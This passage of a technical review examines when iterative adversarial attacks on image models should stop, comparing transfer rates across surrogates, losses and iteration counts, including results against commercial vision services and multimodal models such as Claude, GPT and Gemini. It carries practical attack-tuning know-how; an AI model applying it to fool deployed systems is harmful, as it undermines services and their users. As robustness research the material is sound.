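Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which going further does not help. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. They then added an artefact to two central pixels, giving them values with opposite signs in images of a 3 and the same sign in images of a 7. Only the quadratic model could use this pattern, which was enough to predict the digit perfectly.

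Both models remained easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one no longer fooled the other, so an attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both. More steps on one model would have moved the image further past that model's boundary only, as in the linear example with a cosine of zero. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has this property.

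Zeng and colleagues report a less extreme mismatch for targeted attacks on ordinary photographs. They compared models on attacked images using Grad-CAM, which maps the regions of an image that contribute most to a class score. The regions that mattered for the target class differed widely between models. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its regions covered an average of only 38% of ResNet-50's. Raising the target's logit further through one region may therefore do little for a model whose score depends on another region.

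Their attack computes the gradient on nine partial copies of the image as well as the whole image. This spreads the target class over many regions, raising coverage to 65%. With VGG-16 as the source model and the cross-entropy loss unchanged, average targeted success rose from 0.2% to 10.2%, compared with 7.7% for the plain logit loss. An attacker can therefore improve targeted transfer considerably without fixing the vanishing gradient, although this attack processes ten images at each step instead of one.

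### Do deeper examples fool more models?

Carlini and Wagner made depth an explicit setting. Their attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times the following function:

f(x′) = max( max z_k − z_c, −κ ), over the classes k other than c

The first term inside the outer brackets is the negative of the target's lead, so the function falls as the lead grows, until the lead reaches the confidence parameter κ. Beyond that, only a smaller perturbation can improve the result. With κ = 0 the attack aims for an image right at the boundary, and with κ = 20 it aims for one where the target's logit is 20 above the next highest.

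To test transfer, they trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST digits. The success rate rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then stayed near 100%. Against a defensively distilled black-box network, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. This is the clearest evidence that deeper examples transfer better. It also helps separate the effect of depth from that of the number of iterations, because the attack keeps optimising after success even with κ = 0, but uses those iterations to shrink the perturbation.

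The experiment with κ doesn't separate the effect of depth past the boundary from the effect of perturbation size. The attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, and going deeper generally requires a larger perturbation. The gain in transfer could therefore come from size alone, as in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with enlarged perturbations. To rule this out, an experiment would have to vary κ while holding the perturbation's size constant.

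Pushing further past the boundary also has a practical limit. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the test with another attack and 9,000 MNIST examples for each value of κ. Average transfer success on a distilled network peaked at nearly 98% at κ = 50 and declined at higher values because the attack often could not find any image with such a large margin on the surrogate.

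Demontis and colleagues contrast minimum-distance attacks with fixed-budget ones, which they call maximum-confidence attacks. They state that maximum-confidence examples tend to transfer better, but they cite earlier work for this and used only maximum-confidence attacks in their own experiments, so they provide no direct comparison. In their drawing of the claim, the maximum-confidence example is both further past the boundary and further from the original, so the drawing again doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of perturbation size.

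Another of their results is a reason not to use distance past the surrogate's boundary as a general guide to transfer. Models with less regularisation, which can learn more irregular functions, were easier to fool in a direct attack. But they were worse surrogates on average than smoother models of the same type, even with the same budget. An attacker who chose the surrogate on which the loss rose most would often have picked one whose adversarial examples transferred less well.

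Tramèr and colleagues compared a single gradient step with an attack that searched only the small region around an image in which the network is exactly linear. The linear-region search could find smaller perturbations, but only 17% of its successful examples transferred to a second network, compared with 95% for the gradient step. This result is consistent with the margin argument, but the attacks differ in more than how far they go past the boundary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of margin.

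The link between κ and transfer is much weaker on commercial systems. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack against image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. In many cases, a large κ did not raise the success rate. The gap between the surrogate's probabilities for the top two classes predicted transfer better than the gap between their logits.

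The difference between the logit gap and the probability gap matters because probabilities stop changing long before logits do. In a two-class model, a logit lead of 1 gives a probability gap of 0.46, a lead of 5 gives 0.99 and a lead of 20 gives almost 1. If the probability gap is the better guide, most of the benefit of going deeper comes soon after the input crosses the boundary. Another, simpler explanation is that Mao and colleagues used several kinds of surrogate, whose logits may differ in scale, so the same κ need not mean the same depth on each.

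They also found that the overall length of the perturbation predicted transfer far better than its largest change to any pixel value. Increasing the length while keeping the largest change fixed gave good transfer. A longer run can increase the average change without changing ε, and that increase may therefore be enough to improve transfer.

The usual success rate can hide some of the benefit of continuing an attack past the boundary, because it counts moving the true class from first to second place in the black-box model's output the same as moving it to fortieth. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* uses the true class's rank after the attack instead. By this measure, attacks that were stronger on the surrogate also transferred better, although the usual rate had led many researchers to believe the opposite. An attacker who needs only a wrong top label does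 not benefit from pushing the true class from second to fortieth place. The lower rank matters more against a service that returns several labels, as commercial systems usually do, because a true class in second place would still appear in the answer.

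## Surrogate overfitting: why further steps could hurt

An attack that continues after it succeeds keeps raising the surrogate's loss, but some of that increase may depend on features of the surrogate that other models do not share. This is called surrogate overfitting. Researchers often use it to explain why iterative attacks transfer poorly, and it is the main argument for stopping an attack soon after the crossing step.

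### The analogy with training

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data by learning details that do not hold for new data. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example with training a model. The pixel changes correspond to the model's parameters, the surrogates to the training data and the black-box models to new data. Attacking one surrogate with a 299 by 299 colour image is then like fitting 268,203 parameters to a single training example.

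The analogy is a poorer guide to when the attacker should stop. Someone training a model can hold back some of the data and stop when performance on it gets worse. An attacker could use a second public network in the same way, but this method relies on the assumption that old and new data come from the same source, and a commercial classifier may resemble neither the surrogate nor the second network. Stopping an attack early also usually makes the perturbation smaller, as well as less fitted to the surrogate, because the perturbation starts at zero and grows.

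Overfitting can also mean two things here. Later steps may raise the surrogate's loss and leave the black-box model's loss unchanged, which only wastes computation. Or they may lower the black-box model's loss, which would undo earlier progress and make a longer attack transfer worse than a shorter one.

Later steps can hurt transfer after earlier ones helped only if the surrogate's gradient becomes a worse guide to the black-box model as the attack proceeds, or if the budget stops the useful pixel changes before the harmful ones. Suppose two linear models share three pixel values, and the gradient entries are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 on the surrogate and 0.03, 0 and −0.02 on the black-box model. A sign step of one level raises the surrogate's loss by 0.06 and the black-box model's by 0.01, even though their gradients have opposite signs at the third pixel value. Because the gradients of linear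 models never change, every later step inside the budget adds the same amounts.

### The first results

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that iterative attacks transferred somewhat less well than one-step attacks, and they recommended using one-step attacks on black-box models.

They also noticed that the examples hardest to resist through adversarial training were less likely to transfer. At a budget of 16 levels, one network trained on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class correctly classified 73.9% of new examples of that kind, but only 1.5% of iterative ones. So the iterative attack was stronger against a known network but weaker against an unknown one. The comparison does not show whether the number of steps or the size of the resulting perturbation caused the weaker transfer.

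A year later, Dong and colleagues gave the explanation that most later papers repeat. An FGSM example "underfits" the surrogate where the decision boundary is not approximately straight. I-FGSM follows the gradient greedily, so it can end in a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss and "overfit". They link these maxima to holes like the one in the region that VGG-16 classifies correctly.

I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 every time, but its adversarial examples transferred to Inception-v4 less often than FGSM's did. Dong and colleagues tested examples from four surrogates, each on six other networks, and I-FGSM transferred less often than FGSM in 22 of the 24 comparisons. In both exceptions, the black-box model was Inception-v3 and the surrogate was a related network. With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, for example, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 35.8% of the time and FGSM 32.7%.

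### What the iteration test varied

Dong and colleagues then varied the number of iterations, T, from 1 to 10, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16 levels. As T increased, I-FGSM's success on the three black-box models fell gradually, while success stayed high for MI-FGSM, the version with momentum. Both attacks are identical to FGSM at T = 1, so the main results also give each attack's success rates at T = 1 and T = 10.

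| Black-box model | T = 1, both attacks | T = 10, I-FGSM | T = 10, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

They concluded that iterative attacks easily overfit the surrogate. But their algorithm sets the step size to ε/T, so the step size fell from 16 levels to 1.6 as the number of steps T rose from 1 to 10. Each point on the curve therefore comes from an attack with a different step size, not from one attack stopped at different times. The average pixel change probably fell too, because some pixel values reverse direction during a ten-step run.

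MI-FGSM also shows that the number of steps on one surrogate cannot fully explain poor transfer. It takes as many steps as I-FGSM and fools the surrogate just as often, yet transfers more than twice as well to all three networks. Dong and colleagues found that its successive steps point in more similar directions. They suggest this helps the attack escape regions peculiar to the surrogate, but also mention that it makes the whole perturbation longer, which may itself help transfer.

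Another of their experiments comes closer to continuing a single attack. They fixed the step size at one level and raised the budget from 1 to 40, so the number of steps grew with it. If the attack takes one step per level, as the rule α = ε/T implies, a ten-step I-FGSM run is the first quarter of a forty-step run. The iterative attacks soon fooled the surrogate every time, so many of the added steps were post-success iterations. Success on ResNet-152 still kept rising, roughly in proportion to the budget. Further steps therefore seem to have helped I-FGSM while the perturbation could still grow, but the experiment didn't test further steps after the perturbation had reached a fixed limit.

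### More surrogates

If I-FGSM transfers poorly because it overfits one network, attacking several networks at once should help it more than it helps FGSM, much as extra training data helps a model that is prone to overfitting. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the combined model and tested the adversarial examples on a fourth. The table compares the results with the average from attacking the three networks separately, at the same budget and with ten steps for I-FGSM.

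| Black-box model | One surrogate: FGSM | One surrogate: I-FGSM | Three surrogates: FGSM | Three surrogates: I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 45.7% | 72.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.1% | 39.9% | 61.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.8% | 21.9% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.1% | 19.4% | 35.9% | 43.5% |

I-FGSM was no better than FGSM with one surrogate and between 8 and 26 percentage points better with three. This supports the overfitting account more directly than the iteration test does, because the step size and the number of steps stay the same while the surrogates change. It is weaker evidence about when to stop, because a combination of networks may take longer to fool than a single one, leaving fewer of the ten steps after success.

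### Interactions between perturbed pixels

One proposed mechanism is interaction between pixel changes. Two changes interact when their joint effect on the loss differs from the sum of their separate effects. If each change alone raises the loss by 0.1 but both together raise it by 0.5, the interaction is 0.3. An effect that depends on an exact combination of pixels seems more likely to be specific to one network than an effect each pixel has by itself.

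*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) reports a strong negative correlation between interactions and transfer, and partly proves it. According to the paper, several established ways of improving transfer reduce interactions. When the researchers added a penalty on interactions to the attack's loss, transfer improved. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, although the penalty may also have changed other properties of the perturbation.

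*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves that a multi-step attack produces larger interactions than a single step of the same total length. The difference comes from the curvature of the surrogate's loss, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each off-diagonal entry gives the rate at which the gradient for one pixel value changes as another pixel value changes.

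The effect is easy to calculate for an attack that follows the plain gradient instead of its sign, on a loss whose curvature is constant. Let g be the initial gradient along one of the Hessian's principal directions (its eigenvectors) and λ the curvature in that direction. After m steps of size α, the image has moved along it by

g · ((1 + αλ)ᵐ − 1) / λ

For a flat direction, where λ = 0, the distance is gαm. With α = 0.1 and g = 1, ten steps cover 1.0 in a flat direction and 2.6 in a direction with λ = 2. A single step of size 1 covers 1.0 in both. The multi-step attack therefore puts more of its movement into the directions where the surrogate's loss curves upwards most steeply, and another model's loss may not curve the same way.

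But the movement in the flat direction also grows, from 0.2 after two steps to 1.0 after ten. A black-box model that responds only to the flat direction would be easier to fool after ten steps than after two. In this example, the growth of interactions neither helps nor hurts transfer. It could hurt transfer if the two directions require opposite changes to the same pixel values, because the stronger, curved direction would then determine their final values. The proof compares many steps with one equally long step, so it does not show that an attack should stop at the crossing.

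### Gradients near the original image

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that gradients from the first iterations, close to the original image, transfer better than later ones. They tested this with Inception-v3 as the surrogate by running extra iterations before the usual attack and carrying the accumulated gradients over as momentum. Transfer success improved markedly with one extra iteration, was high with five, and levelled off beyond that.

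They interpret the plateau as a sign that gradients from further away add little. That is consistent with the milder sense of surrogate overfitting, but because success did not fall, the experiment gives no evidence that the later gradients hurt.

NGI-Attack spends the first five of its ten iterations collecting gradients, then returns the image to its original state, keeps the momentum and attacks again. Because only five iterations remain to use the budget of 16 levels, it takes two steps of 1.6 levels in each. One step is computed from the image itself and the other from a copy in which, on average, a random tenth of the pixels are set to zero. For attacks built on Inception-v3, combining NGI-Attack with MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 45.2% to 61.6% against Inception-v4 and from 7.9% to 12.7% against the vision transformer ViT.

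The masked copies may account for part of this gain, because they give the attack new gradients as well as larger steps. "Near the original image" is also imprecise. Even if the image moves by only 1.6 levels per iteration in the first half, some pixel values can be eight levels, or half the budget, from the original by the reset. The surrogate may have been misclassifying the image for several iterations by then, so some of the gradients that Guo and colleagues value could come from iterations after the attack succeeded.

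They also tried doubling the step size without masked copies. Success rose slightly on normally trained networks but fell by between 5.2% and 9.3% on adversarially trained ones. They attributed this to overfitting as well, the same word Dong and colleagues had used for the effect of many small steps. Unless a study also measures the surrogate's loss, "overfitting" can become a label for any drop in transfer without explaining it.

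### Drift away from natural images

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) proposes a geometric cause. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and many researchers assume that these images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Because different models are trained on natural images, their decision boundaries may roughly agree near this surface, but the training data doesn't force them to agree farther away. According to this account, an iterative attack drifts off the surface and then crosses boundaries that only the surrogate has.

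The most relevant evidence is a pair of loss curves from an ordinary PGD attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The surrogate's loss climbs rapidly, while the loss on Inception-v3, the black-box model, levels off early but does not collapse.

The attack's settings may also explain the stall. The attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, in steps of 0.006, so a value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit at the fifth of ten steps. If the black-box loss depends mainly on the size of the perturbation, it would level off around when the perturbation stops growing. The surrogate's loss could keep rising because later steps can still improve the combination of pixel values within the limit.

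In a second test, Liu and colleagues measured how much the attack changed each network's internal features, using one minus the cosine similarity between the features before and after. Under PGD, a large change in the surrogate's features did not reliably predict a large change in the other networks' features. The relation was more consistent under their own method, MABT, which learns a better starting perturbation and applies an operation meant to remove unnatural detail from the image before it enters the surrogate. By default, the operation shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again.

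MABT raised PGD's average success on twelve black-box models from 15.2% to 28.6%. The resizing alone gave 20.2%, and the learned starting point alone gave 20.0%. If the gain came mainly from staying near natural images, tools trained to restore natural images should work best, but the results are mixed. Replacing the resizing with Tiny-SD, an image-generating diffusion model, gave 33.1%, while a trained denoising network gave only 21.3%. Resizing may help simply by preventing the attack from relying on fine detail that only the surrogate uses.

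Distance from natural images also can't by itself explain why FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in most of Dong and colleagues' comparisons. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so there is little reason to think its images stay closer to natural ones than I-FGSM's do. The explanation would need a further claim about the direction in which each attack moves images away from natural ones.

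### Perturbation size on commercial services

Mao and colleagues also compared one-step with iterative attacks in their tests on commercial image-recognition services, as these stood in 2022. On object recognition, the misclassification rate was higher for FGSM than for PGD, by 7 percentage points with ResNet surrogates and about 15 points with VGG surrogates. They concluded that attacks which use too much information about the surrogate transfer less well, and that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable information, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' later claim.

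Mao and colleagues also counted how often a service gave an image the same wrong class as the surrogate did. On this stricter measure, FGSM had practically no advantage over PGD with ResNet surrogates, so most of the extra errors FGSM caused did not match the surrogate's errors.

Another of their experiments suggests where those errors may have come from. They randomly added or subtracted 0.1 from every pixel value, on a 0-to-1 scale, and tried up to 1,000 of these perturbations until one fooled the surrogate. This method uses no gradients and gives the longest perturbation possible when each pixel can change by at most 0.1. The table compares its misclassification rates with the averages for all their attacks on ResNet surrogates.

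| Service | Random perturbations that fooled the surrogate | Average of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | 23.2% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | 19.3% |
| Alibaba | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| Amazon | 16.5% | 7.1% |

The averages include attacks designed to keep perturbations small, which makes the random perturbations look stronger by comparison. Still, the comparison shows that size alone can cause many errors on these services. FGSM's perturbations are usually longer than PGD's at the same budget, which could explain FGSM's lead even if PGD does not overfit. Mao and colleagues caution that their ranking of attacks holds only for the settings they chose.

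*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* measured perturbation size and transfer during I-FGSM runs and found that they rose together. With the step size fixed, more iterations improved transfer until it levelled off. The paper therefore attributes I-FGSM's reputation for poor transfer to its small step size, not its number of iterations. But a long enough I-FGSM run transferred better than FGSM, whose perturbation is already almost as large as the budget allows, so size was not the only influence. The additional gradients must also have improved the perturbation's direction for other models, which is the opposite of what overfitting predicts.

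### Measuring transfer by rank

The same paper's case that stronger attacks transfer better is based on the interest class rank, which is the position of the class of interest when all classes are ordered by score. In an untargeted attack, this is the true class, and the attack succeeds in the usual sense as soon as its rank reaches 2. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the rank can go as far as 1,000.

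The rank can also be converted into stricter success rates. If an attack has to push the true class out of the top ten, it succeeds when that class's rank is 11 or more. In a targeted attack, the rank is that of the target class, so a rank closer to 1 is better for the attacker.

To vary the strength of the attack, the researchers used the Carlini–Wagner loss, cross-entropy and a new loss called relative cross-entropy. The new loss is the cross-entropy of the true class minus the average cross-entropy over all classes. Its gradient pushes the true logit down and all the others up equally, whatever the model predicts. All three attacks ran for 20 steps of four levels each, with a budget of 16, and all fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate every time. The table gives the average rank of the true class on each network and the ordinary success rate on two black-box models.

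| Loss | ResNet-50 rank | DenseNet-121 rank | DenseNet-121 success | Inception-v3 rank | Inception-v3 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 390 | 14.8 | 76.5% | 5.5 | 34.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 34.2 | 75.4% | 7.5 | 34.8% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 72.1 | 75.8% | 13.4 | 36.8% |

The attack that pushed the true class furthest down the ranking on the surrogate also pushed it furthest down on the other models. This contradicts the claim that a stronger attack always transfers less well. But the ordinary success rate barely changed. On DenseNet-121, the true class's average rank number rose almost fivefold, while success fell by 0.7 percentage points.

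The comparison also leaves the question of when to stop largely open, because it changed the loss but kept the number of steps the same. The paper does report that more iterations raised the true class's average rank on black-box models, but the average doesn't show how the gain is spread across images. An average of 72 could come from nine images whose true class is second and one whose true class is 702nd. Later steps could therefore raise the average without fooling the black-box model on any more images, by pushing the true class further down on those that already fool it.

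## How black-box success changes as the attack runs on

Researchers can measure the effect of post-success iterations by saving the image after every iteration of a single run and testing each saved image on models not used in the attack. Suya and colleagues did this for 11 variants of the I-FGSM attack. Other researchers compared separate runs of different lengths. Most of these studies found that targeted attacks benefit from many more iterations than untargeted attacks do, and that the best number of iterations depends on the black-box model.

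### One run, tested at every iteration

Suya and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks at once (DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16). The black-box models included four ordinary networks, such as DenseNet-201, and two adversarially trained ones. They used only 100 test images, all classified correctly by every black-box model, and a budget of 16 levels. Their step size was the budget divided by the usual number of iterations, or 1.6 levels for untargeted attacks (10 iterations) and 0.4 levels for targeted ones (40 iterations).

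Most of the targeted attacks fooled DenseNet-201 more often after 100 iterations than after 40. In a later test, every attack ran for 30 minutes per batch of five images. The success rate of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing of the image, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. SMIMI-FGSM, which also uses gradients from different regions of the image, improved from about 75% to about 85%. The attacks had fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped at that point would have missed most of MIDI-FGSM's gain.

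Some of the early gain may come from larger perturbations, since at 0.4 levels per step the largest pixel change can keep growing until step 40.

The curves also fluctuated. Late in its run, MIDI-FGSM's success moved up and down between 70% and 80%, so two stopping points could differ by up to ten of the 100 test images. The attacker can't tell which stopping point is better.

In an untargeted attack on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, however, SMIMI-FGSM's success peaked at around ten iterations, while the surrogates' loss kept rising until the end of the run. A pixel value moving by 1.6 levels per step can first reach the 16-level limit at iteration ten. The attack may therefore have improved against the black-box model only while the perturbation could still grow freely, with later iterations fitting the perturbation more closely to the surrogates. Suya and colleagues did not repeat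 the run with another step size, which would show whether the peak shifts when pixels can reach the limit earlier or later.

### Why the surrogate's success and loss are poor guides

Once the success rate on the surrogate reaches 100%, it no longer shows whether later iterations help or hurt the attack on other models. An image that barely fools the surrogate counts as a success, just like one that fools it by a wide margin.

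An attacker can't reliably tell when to stop from the surrogates' loss, even though it keeps changing. In the targeted attack on DenseNet-201, the loss continued to fall slightly after black-box success had levelled off, somewhere between 500 and 750 seconds into the run. Waiting for the loss to settle would have wasted some time but probably lost little black-box success. In the untargeted attack on the adversarially trained model, waiting would have taken the attacker well past the peak in black-box success. The attack was still making progress on the surrogates in both runs, and nothing in that progress shows whether black-box success has levelled off or is falling.

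Suya and colleagues suggest, as a possible workaround, continuing as long as surrogate success or loss has not stagnated, but their own result for the adversarially trained model is a counterexample. They more firmly advise running attacks until black-box success levels off, which is possible for a researcher with access to the black-box model but not for an attacker who cannot query it.

### Targeted attacks over hundreds of iterations

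Zhao and colleagues argued that targeted transfer had seemed difficult partly because researchers stopped their attacks too early, typically after 20 iterations or fewer. They attacked 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels in steps of 2, and used momentum, random resizing and a smoothed gradient in every attack. A pixel value can therefore reach its limit at step 8, which is earlier than any iteration count they reported. The table gives targeted success rates for four of their twelve pairs of models.

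| Surrogate → black-box model | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 7.7% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | Logit | 13.5% | 35.3% | 38.7% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
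| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | Logit | 3.3% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 0.8% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | Logit | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.3% |

With the logit loss, success rose between 20 and 100 iterations and again between 100 and 300 for all twelve pairs, but the gains shrank quickly. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, success rose by about 0.43 percentage points per iteration between 20 and 100, and by about 0.05 between 100 and 300. Weng and colleagues repeated this attack five times and obtained averages of 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% at 20, 100 and 300 iterations, so the pattern does not depend on a single run.

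Cross-entropy gained much less, as expected from its tendency to stop widening the target's lead. It gained nothing with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The three rates in the table correspond to seven, four and six images out of 1,000, and the rates on the other two black-box models were just as close to zero. Running an attack for longer therefore helps little if the loss does not move the image towards features that other models recognise as the target class.

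The number of iterations can also change which attack looks better. Zhao and colleagues tested a third loss, from *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it was no better than cross-entropy after 20 iterations (26.7% against 26.9%), but it was well ahead after 100 (53.0% against 39.4%). From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, its highest reported success rate was 8.3%, at 100 iterations, and it fell to 7.7% at 300. Even targeted success therefore does not always keep rising with more iterations, though this drop is only six images.

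Random changes to the image at each step seem to be essential for targeted transfer. In Zhao and colleagues' curves, random resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or gradient smoothing alone added little to the plain attack however long it ran. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) gives similar figures for targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 with the logit loss. The plain attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time at 10, 100, 200, 300 and 400 iterations. With random resizing, success was 0.2% at 10 iterations, 1.2% at 100, 1.7% at 200, and 1.5% at both 300 and 400.

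*CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes attacks built for a competition on adversarial attacks and defences, reports a targeted momentum attack run for 1,000 iterations. The attack fooled its surrogates on at least 96.4% of images, but fewer than 1% of the examples transferred. When the attack randomly altered the image before each gradient calculation, considerable transfer appeared from about 100 iterations.

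This change also made the surrogates harder to fool, and success on them passed 90% only after 1,000 iterations. Some of the extra iterations were therefore spent on images that did not yet fool the surrogates. In any study that adds randomness to the attack, black-box success rises partly because the attack continues after fooling the surrogate and partly because it fools the surrogate on more images. Recording the iteration at which each image first succeeds on the surrogate would separate the two effects, but none of these papers reports results that way. The second effect is probably small in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, since both losses reached near-perfect success on the surrogate.

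### Untargeted attacks

Untargeted attacks succeed on black-box models much sooner than targeted ones. Zhao and colleagues plotted both on the same axes, and the untargeted curves rose within a small fraction of the 300 iterations that the targeted attacks needed. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it gains less from further steps that make one particular class more convincing.

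Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, measured success from 1 to 10 steps on 200 images. Success rose with every step, but by less each time. Their attack gives some of the surrogate's connections less weight when it backpropagates gradients, so the curve is not for ordinary I-FGSM. They were testing whether a one-step attack is enough to rank two versions of their method, and found that it is, because the version that was better after one step stayed ahead as the number of steps grew.

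By contrast, a more recent paper, *The Power of Decaying Steps* by Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), found that black-box success fell in longer runs. They ran I-FGSM on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 levels and tested the examples on Inception-v3. Success was highest at two iterations, at 37.1%, and fell to 15.5% at 20. The momentum version also got worse in longer runs.

Tao and colleagues blame the fixed size of the sign step. They rewrite the update for pixel value i so that it looks like ordinary gradient ascent:

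α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

The fraction in brackets acts as the step size for that pixel value. Ordinary gradient ascent slows down near a maximum because the gradient shrinks. Here the fraction grows as the gradient shrinks, so the pixel value keeps moving by the same amount. With α = 0.8, a gradient entry of 0.01 gives a fraction of 80 and an entry of 0.0001 gives 8,000, but the pixel value moves by 0.8 levels in both cases. The pixel value can therefore keep jumping back and forth across the maximum instead of settling there.

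This explains why a sign attack may not converge, but it explains the fall from 37.1% to 15.5% less convincingly. In their formulas, the step size is ε/T. If they used that rule here, the two-iteration attack took steps of 8 levels and the 20-iteration attack took steps of 0.8. Smaller steps overshoot by less, so overshooting alone should make the longer run better. As with Dong and colleagues' iteration curves, the longer run is also not a continuation of the shorter one, and its average pixel change was probably smaller.

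Plain I-FGSM doesn't always peak so early. In *LGV* (2022), with a single network as the surrogate, the attack's success peaked at around 50 iterations on all eight black-box models. *LGV* then replaced that network with 40 versions of it, made by training it for ten more epochs and saving the weights four times per epoch. With these 40 versions as the surrogate, success still peaked at around 50 iterations on black-box models from the ResNet family, but on Inception-v1 and Inception-v3 it was already falling by then.

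In that comparison, the attack and its length stayed the same while the black-box model changed. Late steps may therefore rely on features that one family of architectures shares but others lack, which would be partial surrogate overfitting.

### Face recognition

Two studies of face recognition also found that longer attacks transferred better. *StyleAT* (2026) is the more relevant because it ran the DiffPrivate attack without its usual rule of stopping as soon as it fools the surrogate on a pair of faces. The researchers suspected that optimising for success on the surrogate might harm transfer, in which case a weaker attack with fewer iterations should transfer better. To test this, they ran the attack for fixed numbers of iterations, starting at 20.

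The transfer score T is the average success rate on six other models divided by the success rate on the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate 80% of the time and the other models 40% of the time on average, T is 0.5. T did not fall as the number of iterations grew. Both T and success on the surrogate were highest at 70 iterations, so average black-box success, which is the product of the two, should also have been highest there.

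The other study, *Face-Off* (2020), compared 100 and 800 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack and found better transfer at 800, though the attack took longer to run. This attack targets a set confidence κ, and 100 iterations may sometimes be too few to reach it. The longer runs may therefore have transferred better because they went further past the surrogate's decision boundary.

### Commercial multimodal models in 2026

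*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports the most recent results by iteration count. Its attack makes the features of one image resemble those of another. The attack used five surrogates, including three versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, with a budget of 16 levels and a step size of one level. The six black-box models were Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Each model described the altered image and the image it was meant to resemble, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. A rating of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success.

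| Iterations | Mean success on the six models | Successes out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% | 417 |
| 300 | 85.5% | 513 |
| 400 | 82.5% | 495 |
| 500 | 84.5% | 507 |

Success rose on all six models between 100 and 300 iterations. A pixel value could reach its maximum allowed change by step 16, so a larger maximum change cannot explain the rise. At 400 iterations, success was lower than at 300 on every model. At 500, it was higher than at 300 on two models, the same on one and lower on three.

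The gain up to 300 iterations is large, but the differences after that are small enough to be mostly chance. The gap between 300 and 500 iterations is six successes out of 600. The fall at 400 is more consistent across models, but all six were tested on the same 100 image pairs, so a few images that turned out badly could have lowered every score. These pairs also seem to have been easier than average, since the attack's mean success after 300 iterations was lower, at 75.0%, on the full set of 1,000 pairs.

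In August 2026, the researchers also tested the 300-iteration attack on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and it succeeded 66.7% of the time on average. They did not test other iteration counts on these models, so the best count for them could be different.

### Choosing when to stop

Most attackers in these studies fix the number of iterations in advance. A fixed count is easy to reproduce, and researchers have some guidelines from experience, with about ten iterations for a standard untargeted attack and about 300 for a targeted one. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used 300 steps for its attacks on commercial multimodal models. But the same count has to suit every image and every black-box model. *LGV* chose 50 iterations based on validation success, and had to favour one of its two surrogates because no single number was best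 for both.

Stopping at the first success on the surrogate saves the most computation. Suya and colleagues' curves show how much this can reduce transfer, and *StyleAT*'s comparison provides no evidence that stopping early protects it. Waiting for the surrogate's loss to level off avoids stopping too soon, but runs the attack too long when black-box success peaks before the loss levels off.

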